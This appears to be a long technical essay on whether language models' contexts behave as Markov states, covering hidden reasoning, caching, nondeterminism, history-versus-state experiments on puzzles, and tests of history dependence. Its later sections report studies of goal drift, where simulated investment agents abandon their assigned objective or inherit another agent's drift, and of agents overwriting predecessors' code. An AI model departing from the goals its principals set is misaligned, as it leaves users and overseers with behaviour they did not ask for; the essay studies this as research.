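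For more recent models, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that ties each block of reasoning to the exact instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. For the accounts it covers, if the developer has changed any of these, the system rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected reasoning and continues. The check is meant to stop people from replaying reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. *Preserved thinking* also recommends a simple form of compaction that restarts the conversation from a summary with no earlier reasoning, and states that Claude models train on long tasks with this scheme. Losing earlier text is therefore part of how those models' policies were trained, and a theory of their training has to include it.

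The visible list of messages can also include text that the model no longer reads, such as Anthropic's temporary reminders, which stay in the list after they expire. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* explains that developers receive the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so they cannot read it in a transcript, though it may still influence the next answer. If a request includes reasoning from an unlinked account, the system drops that reasoning for certain models and continues without an error. The same saved transcript can therefore give the model different inputs depending on which account sends it.

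The token-level MDP can accommodate hidden reasoning if the state includes it. Calculating next-token probabilities from the visible messages alone would use the wrong context.

### Cached calculations and rounding

A language model stores intermediate results, called activations, for the tokens it has processed, which saves it from repeating the work at every new token. With exact arithmetic, this cache adds nothing to the state. For fixed model weights, the cache is a function g(s) of the context, so once s is known, g(s) provides no further information about the next token:

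P(a | s, g(s)) = P(a | s).

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that its programming assistant, Claude Code, sends the full context with every request because the model retains nothing between requests. The cache saves work only where the start of the new request exactly matches text processed earlier. The match must be exact because later activations depend on earlier tokens. If a system deleted a paragraph but reused activations calculated while the paragraph was present, the cache could contain information missing from the remaining tokens, and the state would have to include the cache.

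Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change a sum slightly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the unexplained variation in model outputs to this rounding effect. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits its additions. A user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though no information passes between the requests.

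The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

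Caching can also alter the rounding, because it can change the order in which numbers are added. If the software handles tokens in blocks of 32 and keeps cached and new tokens in separate blocks, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones need five blocks, while the same 128 tokens processed together need four.

For the theory, one can treat the server's load n as randomness in the policy. The tokens then determine only the average of the probabilities π(a | s, n) over the loads that occur with that context. This average is an ordinary policy over contexts, so rounding does not invalidate the equivalence results.

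The software that generates responses and the software that updates the model often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, so the model learns from responses that a slightly different policy produced. This mismatch can disrupt training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for it, the reward collapsed partway through. Weighting the updates by the ratio of the two probabilities prevented the collapse, as did making the two calculations bitwise identical without any weighting.

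## Does learning suffer when no state ever repeats?

The context only grows, so it never repeats within an episode. Different episodes can share contexts because every response to a prompt starts from that prompt. In the toy example, a few dozen responses would visit every context many times. But responses of several thousand tokens soon diverge, and most of their later contexts occur only once in training. Summarising earlier text can make different contexts identical, but standard training on single responses does not do this.

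Suppose the toy response had ten tokens and earned 1 point for every token that differs from the one before it. After the first token, the right choice would depend only on the latest token. A learner that kept only that token would have two choices to learn, while one with a separate record for each context would have 1,022, because a and b can form that many prefixes of one to nine tokens.

A language model uses the same weights in every context instead of keeping such a table, so an update after xaa also changes the token probabilities after xba. When no context repeats, experience in one context can help in another only through this generalisation. How much learning suffers therefore depends less on the number of contexts than on how readily the network generalises between contexts that call for the same action.

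### A lock with ten positions

Yuan and Xie first tested this with a combination lock that has ten positions and two actions. The correct action advances the agent by one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every action loses the agent 1 point except the one that opens the lock, which ends the episode. They trained two small neural networks, neither of them a language model, to predict the return of each action. One received the current position as input, and the other received the list of all earlier actions. The network given the position learned the combination and stabilised within 30,000 steps, while the one given the list still could not open the lock after 800,000.

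The two inputs differed in information as well as length. An agent that sees its new position can tell whether its last action was right, because a wrong action returns it to the start. A list of actions such as "a, b, b, a" doesn't reveal the position unless the combination is already known, and the rewards don't help, because every action before the last gives the same reward. A full history would normally include the observed positions too. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of an extra observation and a compact state.

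Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) study a similar lock in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*. Their lock has H digits with A options each, and it may click when every digit so far is right. They prove that if feedback can arrive at every digit, even a learner that uses the complete history as its state needs experience that grows only polynomially with A and H. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm's regret (the total return lost over T attempts compared with the best policy) is at least on the order of √(A^H T).

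### Puzzles with and without the current board

Yuan and Xie then trained two open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three kinds of puzzle. The Sudoku grids had six blanks. The Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, needed six to ten moves. Futoshiki is a number puzzle with "greater than" signs between cells, and these grids had eight to ten blanks. The models gave one move at a time and could see one of three contexts:

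- **Moves only:** the starting board and a list of the moves so far.
- **Board only:** the current board, which Yuan and Xie call the Markov condition.
- **Boards and moves:** the current board, together with every earlier board and move.

Each model first learned from a few thousand worked examples, then went through GRPO training with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The real puzzle environment supplied the boards during GRPO training, but in the final tests a separate model predicted each new board from the previous board and the move. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles.

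| Model | Context | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Moves only | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Moves only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

The context with boards and moves separates two possible causes of the gap. It shows the current board, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it as it does with moves only. It also includes a history that the board-only context omits and that is irrelevant to the best next move. For Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, seeing the boards raised success from 0.1% to 44.4%, and removing the history raised it further to 75.0%. Most of this model's gain on Sokoban also came from seeing the boards. For the smaller model on Sokoban, removing the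 history contributed slightly more than seeing the boards did.

A context with boards and moves never repeats within an attempt, because it grows with every move. Models still learned a great deal from it, but in most cases they learned more without the history. On puzzles harder than those used in training, keeping the history lowered success rates by widely varying amounts. Qwen3-4B solved 30.2% of the harder Sokoban attempts with boards and moves and 31.6% with the board only, but on Futoshiki it solved 16.9% and 42.6%, respectively.

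Yuan and Xie suggest that the redundant history introduces misleading correlations. They also tested how much the Qwen3-4B model trained on boards and moves used each part of its context. Without the current board, its success fell to almost zero on all three puzzles. Without the history, it fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban and from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki. They conclude that the model relied mainly on the current board. The Sokoban result fits this conclusion poorly, although the unfamiliar input format could have caused some of the drop.

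### The claimed ceiling on reinforcement learning

The paper's larger claim addresses an old dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. One test is the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, reinforcement learning after the worked examples lowered this share from 22% to 4% with moves only, but raised it from 28% to 81% with the board only. Yuan and Xie attribute the usual limit on new abilities to using history as the state.

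The results with boards and moves complicate this explanation. The context contained the full history, yet the share rose from 61% to 67% on Sokoban and from 20% to 55% on Futoshiki. Keeping the history did not stop reinforcement learning from reaching new puzzles, at least when the current board was also visible.

Several of the paper's additional experiments help explain why training with moves only failed. In one, the models learned only from worked examples, but from many more of them. Qwen3-4B then solved 57.9% of Futoshiki attempts with moves only, close to the 62.5% it reached with the board only, so a network can learn this puzzle from a list of moves. On Sokoban the figures were still far apart, at 2.2% with moves only and 56.2% with the board only. A likely reason is that a Futoshiki move names a cell and a number, whereas a Sokoban move is only a direction, so the model has to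 trace the player and every box from the start to work out the current board.

The difficulty on Futoshiki seems to be learning from a single score at the end. After the initial worked examples, Qwen3-4B solved at most about three attempts in a thousand with any of the three contexts. Nearly every GRPO group of eight attempts would therefore have contained only failures, and when all the scores in a group are the same, no attempt gets an advantage over another.

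Yuan and Xie removed this problem by replacing GRPO's advantage with the exact advantage of each move. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, this is 0 for a move that can still lead to the solution and −1 for any other. They also skipped the worked examples. Qwen3-4B then solved 54.8% of Futoshiki attempts when given only the moves and 64.8% when given only the board, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 75. Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining gap to a difference in generalisation, because a model that sees only the board automatically treats different move orders alike.

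Training with a long history sometimes failed even with exact advantages. On an easier set of Sokoban puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B solved 94.2% of attempts when its context contained only the current board, and 0.2% when it also included the history of boards and moves. This is the paper's clearest case of the history itself harming training, since both contexts contained the current board and every move received the right credit.

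In another experiment, more training before GRPO removed the harm. Yuan and Xie varied how much they trained Qwen2.5-3B on worked examples before starting GRPO on Sudoku. After 43% of the full amount, the model given boards and moves learned more slowly than the one given only the board. After the full amount, the two performed equally well.

### What the error bounds compare

The theory in the same paper limits how far the best policy found in training can fall short of the optimal one. For a learner that uses action histories, the shortfall in expected return is at most

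H ε_opt + H √C_hist ε_stat,

where H is the number of steps, ε_opt is the error left by the optimiser, and ε_stat is the typical error in the advantage estimates. For a learner that uses compact states from a transition model, the limit is

H ε_opt + H √C_state ε_stat + 2H³ ε_P,

where ε_P is the largest probability, for any state and action, that the transition model gives the wrong next state.

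The coverage terms C_hist and C_state are needed because the learner estimates advantages on its own data, and these estimates may be poor where an optimal policy visits often and the learner visits rarely. At step h, the ratio d*(s₁, a₁…a_h) / d(s₁, a₁…a_h) compares the optimal policy's probability of producing an action history with the learner's. The square of this ratio is averaged over the learner's histories, and C_hist is the largest such average across all steps and rounds of training. C_state is defined the same way, but with the current state and action in place of the history.

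In a Sudoku with six blanks, an optimal policy might fill them from top to bottom, while the learner fills them correctly but in random order. The learner has a 1 in 720 chance of following the optimal policy's order, so C_hist is 720 and its square root is about 27. But different orders can lead to the same board. The least likely combination of board and move on the optimal path has a probability of 1 in 60 under the learner, so C_state is 60 and its square root is about 8.

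This improvement depends on an accurate transition model. With six moves, 2H³ is 432, so the model must make fewer than one error in about 4,300 predictions to keep the last term below 0.1. The term grows only as the cube of the number of steps, whereas the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. Yuan and Xie therefore consider the trade-off favourable for long tasks.

They illustrate the difference with the combination lock, which has ten positions but 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions. However, the two coverage terms are equal for a learner that acts at random. To reach position ten in time for the tenth action, the learner must get the first nine right, and it must then get the tenth right too. The probability is 1 in 1,024 whether the calculation uses positions or histories, so both terms are 1,024. Having few states does not guarantee good coverage, because coverage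 depends on how often the learner reaches the useful ones. Compact states help when many different histories lead to the same useful state, as in the Sudoku example.

Both formulas are also upper limits. The limit is larger for action histories, but a network that generalises well enough might still learn from them much faster than the limit suggests.

### Raters whose reactions change as they read

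A person rating an answer may become amused, confused or frustrated while reading it. Kausik and colleagues model these reactions as internal states that affect the reward but are hidden from the learner. They say that using the whole trajectory as the state is inefficient.

Their reason is that the next observed state in their setup depends only on the current observed state and action, even though the reward may depend on everything before. A learner that treats each trajectory as a separate state has to estimate the same transitions again after every history. With two observed states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a million trajectories but only four state-action pairs.

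Their alternative learns the transitions between observed states separately from the reward for histories. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret over T episodes is at most

( p S √(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C) ) √T,

where S is the number of observed states, A the number of actions and p the number of steps with feedback. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions, and it would grow exponentially with H if every trajectory were a state. The second is the cost of learning the reward. The numbers d_E and d_C measure how complicated the possible reward functions are, and the sum runs over the steps with feedback.

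Most of this saving disappears in the token-level MDP. In the paper's example of a language model, the observed state is already the text so far, so S is enormous. When the model writes every token, the learner also doesn't need to learn the transitions, but it must still learn a reward that depends on the whole text. The argument is stronger for agents that deal with users or tools, whose responses the learner cannot predict.

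Kausik and colleagues also show that discarding the history can reduce an agent's reward. In their example, an environment moves between two observed states at random. The agent earns 1 if it takes the second action until the second state appears and only the first action from then on. A policy with access to the history can always earn 1, and it needs to remember only whether the second state has appeared. A policy that sees only the current state and the time cannot tell whether this has happened, so it earns at most 0.75 on average.

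### Models that reason before they act

Yuan and Xie required their language models to give each move without written reasoning. When they allowed Qwen3-4B to reason, it tended to predict later boards and solve the whole puzzle, which defeated the purpose of comparing single moves.

Reasoning models can normally write down an intermediate result or the current state of a problem, which then becomes part of the context. Programming agents can read the current version of a file. Training for both is therefore closer to the condition with boards and moves than to the one with moves only, although a model may record the state incorrectly. For Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, the relevant comparison would be 44.4% with 75.0%, rather than 0.1% with 75.0%. Even this smaller gap may not carry over, because a half-finished proof or essay has no equivalent of the puzzle board, which is known to contain everything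 relevant. The models that predicted the boards also needed 91,000 to 174,000 training examples per puzzle.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test of ordinary reasoning. Its method, Delethink, divides a model's reasoning into chunks, the first of up to 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system clears the context and starts the next chunk with the question, the first hundred tokens of the first chunk and the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk. The model then adds up to 4,000 new tokens, so five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

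Aghajohari and colleagues used this method, Delethink, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They compared it with standard training that kept all 24,000 tokens in the context, running both for 1,000 steps with 1,024 responses per step. Delethink matched or exceeded the accuracy of full-context training and was also ahead at equal numbers of steps. Its lead was far smaller than the gaps on Sokoban and Futoshiki, so these results give little evidence that keeping the full context greatly increased the number of responses needed to learn.

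Delethink's main benefit was that it needed less compute. The compute needed to process a full context grows with the square of its length, while Delethink's grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. At 24,000 tokens the difference was modest: a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 with the full context. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take one H100 processor 7 months with Delethink instead of 27.

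Delethink limits the length of the state, but states still rarely repeat because two attempts will almost never end a chunk with the same 4,000 tokens. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can do without its older reasoning. In mathematics it usually could, even before training with Delethink, but shortening the chunks to 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy throughout training. Two larger models that had not trained with Delethink did worse with it than with the full context on 14-by-14 crosswords, where the words already found may not fit in the text carried forward. On 7-by-7 crosswords, their results were broadly similar either way.

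Yuan and Xie point out that shortening a history does not by itself make the result a sufficient state. One way to check is to test whether an agent still succeeds with the shortened history. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, search for short programs that decide what to keep, update and discard after each step. They judge a program by whether an agent that sees only the program's output performs about as well as a fixed reference agent. On two collections of text-based tasks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the programs kept success close to the reference level while reducing average input by up to 71% and 57%, respectively. People can also read the programs to see what the agent remembers.

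The summaries will repeat if they come from a fixed, finite set. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents of this kind and uses a chatbot as an example. The user's next message and the reward may depend on the entire conversation, but the chatbot chooses its reply based on a summary that it updates at every turn. Different conversations can then share a summary, so experience from one applies directly to the other. The policy can be optimal if the update rule preserves everything that matters for later replies. Otherwise, the chatbot has to use the same distribution of replies for some conversations even when they need different distributions.

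## Does a model act differently in the same situation depending on how it got there?

A model that reads its full context rather than a summary can respond differently to any two histories, even if a person would say they led to the same situation. To find out whether it does, a tester first has to decide which contexts count as the same situation.

Let φ again map each context to a situation. A policy π is Markov relative to φ if, for any two contexts s and s′ with φ(s) = φ(s′),

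π(a|s) = π(a|s′) for every action a.

A policy that breaks this condition is history-dependent relative to φ. The condition is about the model's behavior, unlike Hutter's condition on φ, which was about what the environment does next.

If the full context is the state, then φ, the map from contexts to states, is the identity function. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), for example, defines an agent's state as its interaction history. No two different contexts then share a state, so there are no pairs to compare when testing for history dependence, and even a policy that works carelessly whenever it has made an earlier mistake passes the test.

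A φ that discards too much causes the opposite problem. In the toy example, if φ keeps only the number of tokens written, even the best policy fails the test, because the right second token depends on the first. In the ten-token version, where only the latest token matters, φ can safely keep just that token and the position. The contexts xaab and xbab then match under φ, and a model gains no reward by treating them differently.

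*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this in systems with known states. For instance, two sequences of moves in Connect-4 may lead to the same board, and the first test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after both. A second test checks whether the model distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. Both tests are necessary because a model that ignored its context entirely would pass the first.

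### Measuring the difference

Suppose a programming agent has to repair a function that fails a test. In the direct history, it has read the file and run the test. In the detour history, it has also changed one line, found that the test still fails, and undone the change. The files, the latest test result and the user's request are now the same. Let φ keep only these three things, and suppose that repeated sampling gives the following probabilities for the next action:

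| Next action | Direct history | Detour history |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Run more tests | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ask the user | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A simple measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

TV(s, s′) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π(a|s′)|,

where the sum runs over actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Here it is ½(0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30. Someone who saw only the next action, and had to guess which of the two equally likely histories came before it, could be right at most 65% of the time. KL divergence would also work, but its value depends on the order of comparison (0.28 one way and 0.35 the other). Averaging the distance over many matched pairs gives a measure of the policy's history dependence relative to φ.

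To test whether a model acts differently in the same situation after two different histories, researchers need to group its outputs by their effect rather than compare single tokens. A model might introduce the same command with "Let me" after one history and "I'll" after the other. The distance between the next-token distributions would be large, even though the model would issue the same command.

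Chance also produces apparent differences. If both histories led to the same distribution, the average of the two in the table, 20 samples from each would still differ by about 0.17 on average, and 2,000 samples from each by about 0.02. A test therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs with the same history. *Recursive Semantic Divergence* measures this kind of spread as the difference in meaning among trajectories sampled from one state.

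Many experiments report only success rates, which still give a lower bound on history dependence. If the success rates after two matched contexts are p and q, the distributions over everything that follows must differ by at least |p − q|. But equal success rates are compatible with any amount of history dependence.

### When the history is evidence

The detour agent may be right to ask the user more often, because it has learned that one plausible repair doesn't work. An agent that ignored this might try the same edit again. The history can also show that the user is a beginner or has already rejected a proposal, or contain a promise that the agent still has to keep. In such cases, acting the same way in both contexts would be a mistake.

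The problem in such cases is φ. If φ also keeps the error logs, as Yuan and Xie suggest for debugging, and those logs include the failed attempt, the direct and detour histories no longer match, and the distance of 0.30 is not evidence of history dependence. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues more generally that which states are useful depends on the goal, not on the environment alone. For example, φ may be able to omit how politely the user asked if the goal is a passing test, but probably not if the goal is a satisfied user.

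A defender of the model can use this reply to excuse any behaviour if they may add details to φ after seeing the results, because they can keep adding them until φ is the identity function. The choice of φ therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. One can argue in advance that the discarded details don't affect which action is best, or test whether an agent without access to them does as well.

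One can also change the history so that it carries no useful information. In the debugging example, the agent could add a comment and delete it instead of trying a repair. If it still asked the user four times as often as in the direct history, it would be hard to defend the difference as learning from experience.

### Holding the situation fixed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose testing whether an agent's history caused a failure by freezing the environment partway through a task, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting it continue. A tester can repair past errors, attribute the same text to a different source, substitute an inert history of the same length, or insert an error or summary that was not there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to the common practice of identifying the cause from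 a finished transcript, because a transcript doesn't show whether an earlier event caused the failure or merely came before it.

The frozen environment has to include everything that affects what happens next, even things the agent can't see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark with simulated tool failures, using a fixed rule in place of a language model. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the originals but behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that determined the failures, and saving it removed every difference.

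The restored copies all matched, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. The final grade never differed either. Exact replay matters most when a tester compares individual runs. A comparison of action probabilities can still work with independent random draws if there are enough runs.

A repaired history can also conflict with the environment. If an agent's mistake damaged a file and the tester deletes only the record of the mistake, the agent sees a history that could not have produced the damage. Its reaction is then weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

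### The same requirements in a different order

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to the matched design in *SpecPath* by giving agents the same code and the same final programming requirements, but varying the messages that led to them. In one task, a program has to raise an error if a required password is missing and use a default value if an optional one is missing. The direct version states both rules at once. Another first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with the same two rules. Others repeat the requirements, split them over several messages, or add a temporary rule and cancel it. Two reviewers independently confirmed that all versions ended in the same requirements. The agent started work only after seeing all the messages, so code written partway through could not influence the result.

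The experiment used five tasks and seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.7-Max, each in two agent frameworks. The average success rate was 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the four alternatives. Wu and colleagues also looked at 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version and had valid results for all four alternatives. The agent failed with at least one alternative in 35 of those cases.

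Wu and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the path, but chance could produce the same figure. An agent with a 10% risk of failure on every run, regardless of history, would have a 34% chance of failing at least once in four further runs. The version that only repeated the requirements had the most failures (19), and the ranking of the versions changed between repeats. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs vary randomly. They ran each condition three times, so comparing the direct runs with one another could supply the missing baseline for this variation.

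*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) varied whether agents taking turns on the same code could see who had made earlier changes. When they could, overwrites became more common, meaning that an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. The researchers had expected the history to stop agents from reversing each other's work. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task, when those edits served a separate requirement. The runs with and without this history matched only at first, because different edits soon produced different code. The history also contained real information about who had done what, but the agents drew the wrong conclusion from it.

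### Information that arrives in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later mentions how many snowballs Jay can make per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Across 15 models, 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so rewording the instructions as pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

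Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Performance in a model's better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the facts. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, also had this problem.

This comparison does not hold the situation fixed. A model given only the first piece has less information than one given the whole instruction, and by the last piece its context also contains its own earlier answers. A smaller experiment with two models comes closer to holding the situation fixed. After the conversation in pieces, the user restated all the pieces in a final message, and the model answered again. The table shows the percentage of successful answers on four kinds of task.

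| How the information arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, restating earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows match if φ keeps the complete set of requirements. Success was still 18 points lower for GPT-4o mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o after the longer conversation, so the average total variation distance is at least about 0.18 and 0.14, respectively, apart from sampling error. The contexts also differed in length and in the model's earlier attempts. But the final message included every fact about the task that those attempts contained, so it is hard to see how depending on the earlier conversation could be useful. Both models date from 2024, and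 the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be for current ones.

### Past errors and who made them

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) varied the content of a model's context while keeping its length fixed, to separate the effects of the two. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

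Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes.

The situations match well here because the score counts an answer as correct if it updates the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. A suitable φ therefore needs only the previous total, the list and the next word. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from training models to predict likely text. Many wrong sums in a document are good evidence that the next one will be wrong too, although they don't help a model add two numbers.

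A model can also respond differently to the same error depending on who appears to have made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other versions, they presented exactly the same claim as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. The most effective external label raised the rate at which a model explicitly rejected the claim by 17 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations.

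The comparison with the model's own reasoning is flawed because the claim appeared once in that version and twice in the others. The versions with external labels used the same wording and number of copies, so comparisons among them avoid this flaw. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the repeated claim 87% of the time when it was labeled as coming from memory, 60% when it was labeled as coming from the user, and 3% when it was labeled as coming from the calculator.

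Whether this dependence is a fault depends on what φ is used for. The source of the error is irrelevant to whether 5 × 16 is 96, but it may matter to whether the model should point the error out, because a user may need to hear about a mistake that a model can correct in its own work without comment. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. An agent might be given the goal of reducing emissions but told to maximise profits first, then return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 random variations of each setting. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of pursuing profits.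 Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens.

To separate possible causes of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long run of one repeated token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction explained little. They then replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings and kept the user's messages. Drift increased with the number of such examples, which suggests that agents continue the pattern in their context. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

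The agents' situations differed across these conditions. An agent that has pursued profits for 64 quarters owns different shares from one that has just started, and it may have to sell them before it can follow its original goal. Its context is also longer, and some runs included emails pressing it to change course. In one version, GPT-4o mini and Claude each continued a history written by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's history than after its own, but most individual differences were not significant.

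*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which kept to a profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift despite pressure from emails and news reports. The same models then took over after 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift across the investment experiments.

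A new model took over GPT-4o mini's investments along with its transcript, and the drift score counts existing investments as well as new ones. In the runs where the assigned goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares. A useful control would be a fresh agent with the same instructions, market and shares but no transcript. The transcript would not be the cause if this agent also kept the old shares, but selling them would be evidence of history dependence.

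The instructions also mattered, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. In a second environment, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because the task was simpler. Inherited drift in the investment task is therefore poor evidence that models generally inherit drift.

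### Persona drift

Researchers use the term persona drift for changes in a model's manner or in how it describes itself. Some attribute these changes to the length of the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work by Li and others that found that models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the original prompt receives less attention as more text follows it.

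The topic of a conversation also appears to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far models' internal activations moved from those typical of a helpful assistant, using 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of topic. Three models drifted only slightly when discussing code or writing, but much further when discussing a user's emotional problems or AI self-awareness. Turn count alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the conversations had the same maximum length. However, a distressed user and a user with a software bug are in different situations and may need different replies.

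*ContextEcho* (2026) examined long programming sessions, including one with 9,643 agent steps, and found substantial drift in some of 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably restore the original persona. One could test the effect of history by asking the same self-contained question at the end of a long session and at the start of a new one. Some differences between the answers might be reasonable, such as a shorter answer for a user who has asked for short answers all day.

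### Histories replaced by summaries

Researchers can also compare histories by summarizing the context, which changes what the model sees but can leave the environment the same. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents worked with simulated apps and could look up the apps' contents again at any time. They still succeeded less often as the context limit tightened, especially on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the same with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Shortening the context affected how reliably the models completed tasks far more than whether they could complete them at all. The models also took more steps, often apparently to recover information missing from the summary. A few summaries caused most of the severe damage.

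These results show that behaviour depends on more than the state of the apps. That dependence may be rational, since an agent that has lost its notes has good reason to look things up again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the first study recreated the environment at 590 points by repeating earlier commands, but didn't measure whether this reached the same state each time.

### Three explanations

If a difference remains after these controls, it could come from useful inference, from a failure to track the situation, or from an objective that refers to the past. These explanations predict different effects from further changes to the context.

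If the difference comes from useful inference, it should disappear once both contexts state what the history implied. In the debugging example, the tester could add "changing this line does not fix the test" to both. If the failed repair mattered only as information, the agent should then ask the user equally often in both contexts. Before that sentence is added, an agent with the history should also do better than one without it.

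A model's history is likely to affect how it acts in games of repeated cooperation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Memory Curse* (2026) in which replacing most of an 80-round record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The rules of the game stayed the same, but the record is a player's main evidence about what the others will do, so a φ that discards it would be a poor choice.

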